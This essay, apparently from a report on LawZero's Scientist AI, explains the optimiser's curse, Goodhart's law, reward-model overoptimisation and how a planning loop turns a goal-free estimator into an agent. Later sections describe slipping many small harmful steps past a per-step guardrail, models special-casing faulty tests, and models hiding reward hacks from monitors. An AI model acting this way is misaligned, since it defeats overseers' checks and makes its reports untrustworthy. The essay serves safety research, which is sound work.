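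Without randomisation, ignoring a prediction's influence becomes more dangerous the further a new model's predictions are from the old model's. For a linear effect and squared error, the extra loss is proportional to the square of that distance, so a change of 0.65, from 0.30 to 0.95, would add 169 times as much loss as a change of 0.05. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using estimates made without randomisation only for small, gradual changes to a deployed model. But a Scaffold that compares 0.30 with 0.95 has to know about two predictions that are far apart.

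Even small errors in the Predictor's estimates can change which answer is published. If the Predictor overstates each of the bank's reactions by 0.011, the two lower self-consistent answers disappear from its estimates, and only a figure of about 0.995 still satisfies the equation. A Scaffold that required an exact match would publish that figure, and the bank would fail with probability 0.98. The tie-breaking rule would not apply, because the Scaffold would have only one answer to choose from. The forecast would also look accurate afterwards, so the office might never discover the mistake.

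The Scaffold could allow for such errors by accepting figures that nearly match. But even if the Predictor predicted the reactions perfectly, a tolerance of 0.014 would let the Scaffold choose any figure from 0.24 to 1.00, instead of one of three. If it chose the least harmful answer, it would publish 0.24 although the true probability would be about 0.25, slightly biasing its forecast towards safety.

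## Downstream search for the estimator's mistakes

The Scaffold that publishes 0.24 exploits a small error that its tolerance allows. Choosing between estimates can introduce this kind of bias even when nobody publishes them and they influence nothing. If the investor privately asks a frozen estimator what each plan for restructuring the bank is worth, and acts only on the plan with the highest estimate, the error in that estimate is not a fair sample of the estimator's errors.

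### The optimiser's curse

People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*, even if every estimate is unbiased. Unbiased here means that repeated estimates of the same plan would average out to its true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for a plan's estimate and μ for its true value. Let a be the plan with the highest estimate and b the plan that is really best. Then V_a is at least V_b, and μ_a is at most μ_b, so

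V_a − μ_a ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The true values alone determine which plan is b, so the error in b's estimate averages zero. The error in the chosen plan's estimate must therefore average zero or more.

Smith and Winkler began with equally good options whose estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options shrink this overstatement, though less than the original paper reported. For three options with true values one unit apart, the paper reported an average overstatement of 0.22. Smith and Winkler corrected this to 0.54 in 2007, after a reader found an error in the simulation.

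Suppose the investor now has 100 plans whose true values average zero, with a standard deviation of $1 million. The estimator's errors are independent and have the same spread. Each estimate is a true value plus an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, million dollars. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages about $3.5 million. Only half the variance in the estimates comes from the true values, so the chosen plan is worth on average half its estimate, or about $1.8 million. The search was still worthwhile, because a plan picked at random would have been worth nothing on average, and even perfect knowledge would have gained only $2.5 million. But if the investor borrows $3 million because of the estimate, the loan will exceed the plan's value by about $1.2 million on average.

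Errors that the plans share distort the choice less. Smith and Winkler mention rival ways to develop an oil field that all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every option looks too good and the ranking stays the same. In the investor's case, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce the winner's average overstatement from $1.8 million to $1.0 million. But the shared error would remain in every estimate, and comparing more plans would not reveal it.

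### Repeated tries against a guardrail

Suppose a guardrail misses 1 per cent of bad proposals, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 bad proposals gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

To bring this down to 1 per cent, the guardrail would have to miss only about one bad proposal in 10,000.

The guardrail's errors are often not independent. If the 100 proposals are variants of one idea, the guardrail will tend to judge them alike. In the extreme case, it misjudges either all of them or none, so there is only a 1 per cent chance that any bad proposal passes, but if one does, all 100 do. On average, one bad proposal passes whether the errors are independent or fully correlated, so correlation makes failures rarer but larger.

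Most real guardrails probably lie in between. Suppose a guardrail misses 10 per cent of the bad proposals in one out of every ten types and catches all the rest. Its overall miss rate is still 1 per cent. A hundred bad proposals of a single randomly chosen type have about a 10 per cent chance of including one that passes, while a hundred of randomly mixed types have a 63 per cent chance. A test that uses many variants of a few bad proposals can therefore make the guardrail look much safer than it is.

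The number of tries also depends on whether a block is final. If it is, each proposer gets one try. If proposers may revise and resubmit, their attempts amount to a search for the guardrail's mistakes, even when they are all honest. An engineer who keeps adjusting a dangerous plan until it passes may believe that he has fixed it.

### Selection without influence

Unlike in the bank run, the reaction function here is flat, because a plan's true value doesn't depend on its estimate. The estimator affects only which plan the investor carries out. The mathematics of performative prediction can describe this too, and Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it covers even adversarial attacks on a classifier. But the two cases need different remedies. A counterfactual oracle, for instance, wouldn't help the investor, because the plans are worth the same whether or not anyone reads the estimates.

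Goodhart's law is a better description of his problem. In its popular form, it holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also selects for the noise in it | The winning plan has an unusually flattering error |
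| Extremal | Search reaches cases where the score no longer tracks the goal as usual | The winning plan is unlike any in the training data |
| Causal | Intervening to raise the score breaks its link with the goal | The investor improves a ratio the estimator relies on without making the bank safer |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the score | A consultant on commission submits plans chosen to score well |

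The optimiser's curse is the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest kind to deal with, because Bayes's rule can be used to calculate how far to discount a high score. Both can be right, because the discount corrects the investor's expectations but doesn't remove the noise from the measure. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because a system's behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

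A small change to the investor's problem shows why. Suppose the estimator can't detect a flaw in one plan in 1,000, and so estimates a $10 million gain from a plan that would lose $5 million. Such flaws add only about $15,000 to the average error per plan, which an ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss, but they reverse the effect of a long search.

| Plans compared | Winner's estimate, no flaws | True value, no flaws | True value with rare flaws |
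|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.2m | $1.1m | $1.0m |
| 100 | $3.5m | $1.8m | $1.1m |
| 1,000 | $4.6m | $2.3m | −$2.3m |
| 10,000 | $5.4m | $2.7m | −$5.0m |

The investor does best to stop at around 50 plans, because a longer list will probably contain a flawed plan, which will be chosen over the sound ones. If no plans were flawed, searching further would always find a better plan on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the tail of the distribution of errors determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful. Average accuracy is a very poor measure of that tail.

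### How reward models fail under search

Reward models provide the best measurements of this effect. A reward model is an estimator that scores a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them, and developers then search for answers with high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far this search can go before the answers get worse. Paying people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then searched for answers that the proxy scored highly and used the gold model to check whether those answers were actually better.

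They tried two kinds of search. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. In both cases, they measured the amount of search by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100.

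The gold score first rose and then fell as the search went on. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

R_best-of-n = d(α − βd)

R_RL = d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000.

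Larger proxies lost accuracy more slowly under search, and more training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger language model to search did not lead to over-optimisation sooner, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failures. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which holds for ordinary answers but fails for the very long ones that a search turns up. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score, as the investor's plans keep improving when none has flaws. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The gold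 model is a stand-in for people's preferences, so the experiment leaves out any gap between its scores and what people want.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when GPT-4 judged quality.

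In a larger study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much further a search can usefully go when the proxy has more data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, searched among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

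For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they predict that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Once K exceeds log M, further search brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Under their rule, ten times as much data justifies adding only about 2.3 to the KL budget. The gain grows even more slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40 per cent, and doubling its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

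For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak scores, compared with 57.1 per cent for M. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, and statistical tests could not distinguish it from √log M. For the larger proxies, the tests favoured √log M when the labels had no noise. This is strong evidence that the returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The study relies on a gold model and leaves testing the law on human preferences to future work.

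### Correcting for the search

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, the distribution of true values expected before seeing any estimates. For the investor's 100 plans, this halves every estimate. He then expects $1.8 million from the winning plan, which is right on average, but he still picks the same plan.

The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of coins. One is known to hold 50 coins. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the known box holds. Other commenters objected that it is often unclear which prior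 to use. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, shows that the best correction also depends on whether the goal is to estimate the winner's value or to limit regret.

LawZero's Predictor is meant to return a Bayesian posterior, which already contains this correction. If it returned the exact posterior and its prior were right, the option with the highest estimate would, on average, be as good as estimated. Aouad and colleagues assume the same property in their theory, where an ideal proxy returns each answer's expected reward given the data. Searching against that proxy eventually stops helping but never does harm. However, a trained network only approximates the posterior, and a long search can find the cases where the approximation is worst.

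A more cautious investor could rank plans by a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true value should exceed with high probability. If he subtracts 1.645 standard errors from each estimate, the bound fails for 5 per cent of plans. For the winner of 100, it fails about 57 per cent of the time, because the search has picked out a plan with a large error. Subtracting 3.29 standard errors would make the bound hold for all 100 plans at once, with 95 per cent confidence. The winner's bound would then be only about $0.3 million, although the plan is worth about $1.8 million on average.

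Such bounds also don't change the ranking of plans when the estimator is equally uncertain about all of them. They help most when the estimator's error margins widen for unfamiliar cases. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds if the data cover the relevant cases. If a flaw goes undetected and the estimate is a confident $10 million, the plan would still pass either bound.

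Ensembles, which combine several separately trained estimators, reduce the errors that their members don't share. If the investor averages four estimators with independent errors, the winner's overstatement falls from $1.8 million to about $0.6 million. If the estimators' errors on the same plan have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to $1.2 million. If two guardrails each miss 1 per cent of bad proposals independently, the chance that at least one of 100 bad proposals gets past both is 1 per cent. If both guardrails miss the same proposals, the chance is 63 per cent, the same as with one guardrail. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can lessen over-optimisation, but *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), which they cite, found that ensembles did not eliminate it.

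A fresh, independent estimate of the winning plan is free of the selection bias, because its error played no part in choosing the plan. In the investor's case, this second estimate averages $1.8 million. The bias returns if he dislikes the second estimate and works down the list until he finds a plan that does well on both.

### Searching less hard

Under quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the investor picks at random from, say, the top 10 per cent of plans instead of trying to find the best one. Any plan is then at most ten times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random choice from the whole list. If one plan in 1,000 is flawed, the chance of picking a flawed one is therefore at most 1 per cent, however long the list is and however badly the estimator misjudges the flaw. The average true value of the plan picked is about $1.2 million, whereas picking the plan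 with the highest estimate out of 10,000 loses $5 million.

The guarantee depends on how safe the original list is, because a choice from the top tenth may be up to ten times as dangerous as a random plan from the whole list. The risk also accumulates. If each choice has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, an investor who makes 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one flawed plan. Quantilisation therefore suits occasional decisions between familiar options better than repeated decisions where one failure would be disastrous.

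Limiting the number of queries works on the same principle. Ten tries against the guardrail with independent 1 per cent errors have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 63 per cent for 100 tries. But the limit has to cover the whole search. Ten investors with ten queries each make 100 tries if they all adopt whichever plan scores best. Limits on KL divergence have a similar purpose. In reinforcement-learning experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping the search early. The penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

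*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a theoretical case for limiting search when a capable agent pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but sufficiently capable optimisation leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable results. The proof describes an extreme case, because it models a very capable agent as one that knows its environment. It also leaves open how to find the right limit in practice. Gao and colleagues could see where their gold score peaked because they had a gold model, but a developer with only the proxy cannot see that peak.

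An estimator can also abstain when a question is too far from its training data, which directly addresses extremal failures. But it has to estimate when to abstain, and a search will favour the flawed plans on which it should have abstained but did not. If abstention catches 90 per cent of the flawed plans, the investor can compare about ten times as many plans before he runs the same risk of picking a flawed one. Abstention may also exclude good plans that are unusual, which are often what people hope a search will find.

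### Learning from the errors a search finds

The obvious repair is to retrain the estimator on the mistakes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of collecting fresh human judgements and training a new reward model at intervals during reinforcement learning. If the distance d is divided equally between k rounds, and the constants α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by

βd log k.

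Ten rounds would therefore add about 2.3βd. The repair reduces the extremal failures described by β but not the regressional loss. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for large k and had not tested its assumptions over several rounds.

Retraining also reopens a return path. If the investor adopts a plan that fails and developers add the result to the training data, the next estimator learns from an outcome its predecessor helped to cause. As with the bank's records, this becomes optimisation pressure only if developers also keep whichever version of the estimator made the investor the most money.

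The records would also be lopsided. Investors carry out plans with high estimates, so they discover which plans the estimator overrated and never try the ones it underrated. Retraining on the results would lower the inflated estimates but leave the others too low, and the estimator would gradually come to undervalue unfamiliar plans.

Developers can avoid part of this by auditing plans before anyone acts on them. An engineer might examine the winning plan, find the flaw and add her verdict to the training data, so the estimator doesn't learn from real outcomes. The search would still determine which cases the estimator learns from. Removing that influence too would take many more audits, because the search is by far the most efficient way to find the estimator's mistakes. If one plan in 1,000 is flawed, an engineer auditing plans at random has to examine about 1,000 on average to find a flaw.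 In a search through 10,000 plans, the winner is almost certain to be flawed, so auditing that one plan will usually reveal a flaw.

A retrained estimator may pass every case the old one got wrong yet have flaws that no search has found, so measuring its reliability still requires random audits. Developers could freeze the estimator again and run new searches before release, but those searches would have to be at least as extensive as the ones its users will run.

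## Goal-directed systems built from an estimator without goals

When people use an estimator to search for the best plan and then carry it out, they supply the goal and the estimator scores the plans. A short program can do the people's part of this. The program and the estimator together form an agent, although the estimator is unchanged.

### How a loop turns estimates into actions

For each available action a, the program queries the estimator for Q(X | c, do(a)), the probability of outcome X if somebody takes action a in circumstances c. It then carries out the action with the highest estimate, adds the result to c and repeats the process.

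Suppose the speculator who has bet against the bank uses the loop to get a frightening story into print. One newspaper has a long record of printing 40 per cent of such stories, and a second has no record. The estimator uses Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so it gives the second newspaper a probability of 1/2 and the loop tries that one first. If the editor refuses, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the loop switches to the first newspaper. The loop has learned from the refusal because it is now part of c, although the estimator's weights haven't changed.

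LawZero's Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which Bengio and colleagues count as a protection against strategies that need a persistent state. But the loop stores the history and passes it back with every query, so the combined system does have memory.

Planning ahead takes only a little more code. The program values each action by

value of a = Σₒ Q(o | c, do(a)) × V(c, a, o),

where o runs over the possible results of the action and V is the value of the best action available after each result. At the last step, the value of an action is simply the estimated probability of X.

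Suppose the speculator has two weeks before his bet expires. Spreading a rumour would give the bank a 0.40 chance of failing. He could instead try to buy a newspaper in the first week, with a 0.7 chance of success. The purchase itself would not affect the bank, but he could then print a forecast of 0.95 in the second week, and the bank would fail with probability 0.95. If the purchase fell through, he could still spread the rumour. The newspaper plan therefore gives the bank a 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 0.79, chance of failing, so the loop tries to buy the newspaper.

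Controlling a newspaper is now a subgoal, though nobody programmed it. If an inspector might close the newspaper, keeping her away would also have a higher value, so the loop would favour that too. Bengio and colleagues warned about these subgoals of power and self-preservation in 2025. Here they come from honest estimates and a rule that picks the largest one.

### What stays free of pressure

The estimates stay free of optimisation pressure. A regulator trying to save the bank can run the same loop with "highest" replaced by "lowest", using the same estimates as the speculator. Training that ignores the consequences of predictions can protect this neutrality. The regulator can then ask the estimator about the speculator's plan and get an honest answer, which an agent trained to make the bank fail might not give her.

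This does not protect the bank. A loop that chooses among 1,000 actions conveys up to 10 bits of information about the preferred outcome at each step, compared with 3.3 for a single choice among ten finished Predictors. Over 100 steps, the loop can convey up to about 1,000 bits, which is enough for an elaborate plan. Like any search, it will also tend to pick actions whose chances of success the estimator overestimates.

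### Karnofsky's case for tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that powerful AI could remain a tool, and criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, for neglecting this possibility. His argument, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, begins with Google Maps. A user who dislikes the suggested route can ask for another, and the software has no goal that would lead it to trick anyone into taking the first one.

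Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can leave out the instruction to act.

The summary lets people reject a terrible plan. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, but a person reading a list of both would presumably choose the second.

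Karnofsky also addressed the worry that a tool would gather data in dangerous ways. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and can only recommend collecting more. He disagreed that self-improving AI must become an agent, because a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. He accepted that somebody might build an agent to gain power over rivals, but thought such a person would ignore safety theory anyway, so the right response was security.

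### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, which quotes Karnofsky's earlier sketch of the tool's code. For each possible action, the program predicts the outcome, estimates its usefulness and keeps the action if it is the best so far. The last line reports the best action to the user. If a programmer changes that line to carry out the action, the program becomes the speculator's loop.

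Yudkowsky's main criticism is that the "report" step involves another optimisation problem. A superhuman plan may be too complicated to explain in full. The only justification for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search tree of billions of positions, and biologists might be unable to check that a recommended DNA sequence cures cancer. The program would therefore have to choose an explanation by predicting what the user will believe after reading it.

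He takes an example of how this could go wrong from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. The forecast was accurate, as was the estimate of 0.95 for the bank. If the program instead chose explanations by how good their results were, it could tell the patient something false because believing it would lead him to act well.

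The reply also questions whether anyone could run the sketch as written, because no program can check every possible action. A computer can work out exactly what any sequence of Rubik's Cube moves will do, but finding a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves took decades of mathematics and programming. A tool that planned better than people would have to invent such methods itself, and its answers would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted.

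These are strong objections to Karnofsky's complete tool, but LawZero's Predictor corresponds only to the function in the sketch that predicts outcomes. It doesn't search for plans or choose explanations, so Yudkowsky's criticisms apply mainly to the code that developers put around it. In the comments on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky said he did not completely deny that a tool might be safer than an agent. He argued that calling a program a tool does not make its mathematics easier to get right.

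Even the prediction function needs a precise question. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection asked whether the function should predict what happens if people carry out a plan, or what happens if the computer outputs the plan. The answers differ when people misread a recommendation or refuse to follow it. LawZero's explicit interventions let the Scaffold submit either query, but its designers still have to choose the right one.

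### Why people turn tools into agents

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if tools are safer, people will replace them with agents because agents are more useful and eventually more intelligent.

The economic half of his argument uses Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step limits how much faster a process can become. Suppose software takes nine seconds to prepare a trade and a person takes one second to approve it. Removing the person saves only a tenth of the time. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the whole process takes 1.09 seconds with the person and 0.09 without, so removing the person makes it about 12 times faster. Faster software therefore increases the economic benefit of removing human approval.

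People may also stop adding much to the decisions. In advanced chess, where human players use chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves and later picked between moves the programs suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, more and more victories came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described a similar progression in his job. He writes a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. He added that the results still surprise him.

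Gwern's second argument is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. He also argues that an agent can always match a tool, since it can learn to only answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument is also only about performance, so it doesn't show that an agent imitating a tool would be as safe as the tool.

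Developers can put a neutral estimator inside a fast agent, so the economic argument does not show that an estimator must acquire goals. The argument from learning is a greater threat to LawZero's design. If letting an estimator choose its own data makes it more accurate, competitors will be tempted to reward it for choosing well, and the results of its choices will then shape its training. Fornasiere and colleagues exclude this feedback from their design. If two theories fit the past equally well, their system averages over both and has no drive to run an experiment to decide between them.

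*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* revisited the dispute eleven years after Karnofsky's post. One commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could. Another noted that language models interpret instructions with more common sense than earlier writers had expected. The standard example of the earlier expectation was a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full.

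Another commenter attributed this common sense to imitation, since language models learn from what people write. LawZero designs its Predictor to explain human text instead of imitating it, so a loop built on the Predictor would not get common sense this way. If careful pouring fills the cauldron with probability 0.98 and flooding the room fills it with probability 0.999, the loop will flood the room unless X also requires a dry floor. Designers could make X "the user approves of the result", and the Predictor could probably predict accurately what the user wants, but the loop would then favour plans that hide the damage from the user.

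### The chess classifier and the three pillars

Fornasiere and colleagues use a chess engine as an example of a system with a goal, because it prefers winning to losing, and a classifier trained with log-likelihood as an example of a system without one. When LawZero's founder and his co-authors drew the same contrast in 2025, Raymond D objected in the online discussion of their paper that he could easily train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. Such a classifier is a player only because somebody labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

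Relabelling isn't quite enough, because some code also has to pick the highest-rated move and play it. That code is only a line or two, though, so the objection is right that the same weights can serve as a classifier or as the main part of a player. Agency is therefore a property of the whole system and can't be determined from the weights alone.

How the classifier was trained still matters. Someone defending the 2025 paper in that discussion replied that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it depends more on outcomes, measures them over a longer period and connects the system more tightly to the world. A classifier trained on a fixed record of old games is near the safe end of this range. One trained on the results of games it played itself has a return path, because it learns from the effects of its own ratings. Training could then favour ratings that steer the game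 into positions it finds easy to win, though the two classifiers might rate most moves alike.

LawZero's account of agency allows for this dependence on the surrounding system. Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree, and call a system agentic to the extent that it scores highly on all of them. The speculator's loop adds two of the pillars to an estimator that already has the other:

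| Pillar | Estimator alone | Speculator's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Affordances: the actions open to a system | Returns a number | Spreads rumours, buys a newspaper, prints forecasts |
| Goal-directedness: preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal | None, if training worked as intended | Prefers the bank to fail |
| Intelligence: gaining and using knowledge efficiently | High | High, thanks to the estimator |

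Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the code around a language model can easily give it a goal. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how a bad actor could use the loop above to do the same to the Scientist AI, by asking it how to achieve some aim and feeding back the result of each action. They proposed technical guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent this.

When a system needs some agency, LawZero wants developers to put it in explicit code that people can audit. For creative work, a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the neutral estimator judges them. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in which a weak but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. The generator is allowed to produce misleading arguments as long as the estimator can recognise them. Bengio and colleagues also allow the Scaffold to consult an untrusted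 agent alongside a guardrail, and accept that this can make the whole system agentic.

Explicit code makes the goal visible, which is an advantage over a preference encoded in a network's weights, but the plans appear only when the program runs and the estimator fills in the probabilities. An auditor could read every line of the speculator's program without finding any mention of a newspaper, so the guardrail has to check the plans.

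### When acceptable steps add up to harm

For a harmful event H, circumstances c and a proposed answer q, the Scientist AI guardrail calculates

Δ = max{0, logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold q))},

where logit stands for the log-odds. The system withholds the answer if Δ is at least a threshold α. With α = 0.5, one release can multiply the odds of harm by up to 1.65. That would raise a probability of 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent, but a probability of 50 per cent to 62 per cent, so the same threshold permits a much larger absolute increase when the danger is already considerable.

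The rule also works only if withholding is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that giving no answer can itself be risky, and that an agent needs a conservative default action for when the guardrail blocks its proposal. An autopilot, for instance, can't just stop flying the aircraft.

Suppose H is the bank's failure, which has a probability of 0.20 if nobody interferes. The guardrail would stop the speculator's loop from printing a forecast of 0.95, but a loop that discards blocked actions and tries the next best will move on to actions with smaller effects. If it finds nine rumours that each raise the log-odds of failure by 0.48, the guardrail will allow all of them. The probability reaches 0.51 after three rumours, 0.82 after six and 0.95 after nine.

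Each rumour passes because the guardrail compares it with doing nothing more from that point on, and that baseline already includes the damage from earlier rumours. The guardrail would approve the same nine rumours even with a perfectly accurate Predictor, so the failure doesn't depend on errors in the estimates. This is why the safety case needs its separate assumption about the exact posterior, which developers have to check or accept unchecked for each harmful event.

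Harm can also be hard to divide between steps. Each of the nine rumours does some of the damage, but in other cases several answers might be harmless alone and dangerous together. The guardrail can catch the last of them only if c includes the earlier ones, which the paper makes optional. The opposite problem can arise when three guardrailed systems act at once and any one of their answers would start a bank run. If each guardrail predicts that the other two systems will release their answers, it calculates an increase of zero because withholding its own answer would make no difference, and all three answers go out. The paper's guarantee covers a single Predictor and leaves interacting ones to future work.

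Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the total permitted increase, A_safe, among the releases. If increases in log-odds add up, a total of 1 spread evenly over 1,000 releases allows 0.001 for each. At a harm probability of 1 per cent, that is about 0.001 percentage points, far too small for any real estimator to measure reliably.

A running total is more practical. With the same limit of 1, the guardrail would stop the speculator after two rumours, when the probability of failure had reached 0.40. Once the total reached the limit, however, the system would have to withhold every answer with any measurable risk, including useful ones. Developers would be tempted to reset the total from time to time, and a loop with a long enough planning horizon could spread its rumours across the resets. Bengio and colleagues mention resets, running totals and changing thresholds as options but leave analysing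 them to future work.

### Optimisation at run time without training

Language models also adapt to feedback while people are using them. Researchers call the harmful version in-context reward hacking: a model finds ways to do better on its apparent goal at the expense of something else, guided only by the feedback in its context. *LCO* (2026), which credits the idea to Pan and colleagues (2024), defines it with two human ratings of everything an agent has done so far, R_h for helpfulness and R_s for safety. If τ₁ is the record after the first step and τₜ the record after step t, in-context reward hacking means that

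R_h(τₜ) > R_h(τ₁) and R_s(τₜ) < R_s(τ₁).

*LCO* distinguishes two ways for an agent to improve its rating. In output refinement, it revises its output in response to feedback. For example, an assistant that writes a financial newsletter might make its headlines more alarming each week as it sees which ones attract readers. In policy refinement, it changes its strategy. If the assistant lacks permission to open a file, it might look for a colleague's password.

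The two inequalities do not by themselves show that feedback caused the harm. An agent might become less safe over a long task just because it has had more chances to make mistakes. A convincing test would compare it with an agent that takes the same number of steps without seeing the results. *LCO* proposes to reduce the problem by penalising side effects at every step. These penalties add up over a task, whereas a separate threshold for each step ignores any side effects below it. But the penalties work only if somebody can estimate the side effects.

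Coding is a cleaner case because researchers can control the feedback and check the answers. *COBALT* (2026) gave language models incorrect test cases that the models could not change. Suppose a program correctly returns 4 for 2 + 2, but a faulty test expects 5. A model that adds a special case to pass the test raises its score and breaks a correct program. *COBALT* found that even the latest models often responded to incorrect feedback in this way. Adding faulty tests to the training data reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. An earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench (Zhong and colleagues, 2025), had studied models that could tamper with the tests. *COBALT* shows that a faulty score can mislead an agent even when the agent cannot tamper with its scorer.

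A model doesn't have to understand a scorer's weakness to exploit it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to raise the share that benefit from the score's mistakes. If one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw and all such answers score near the top, they make up a tenth of the best 1 per cent. If a program then puts those best answers into the next prompt as examples, the model will produce more like them without any change to its weights. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) likewise treats adaptation through context and feedback as a form of reinforcement learning that leaves the model's parameters fixed.

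When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's context, so a successful trick might spread between them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) investigates this. In its coding experiments, models submitted code containing a reward hack while their written reasoning omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate or preventive. The models could recognise the mechanisms as reward hacks, but made excuses for them when judging their own work. A monitor could therefore miss the hack if it reads only an agent's reasoning or relies on the agent's assessment of itself.

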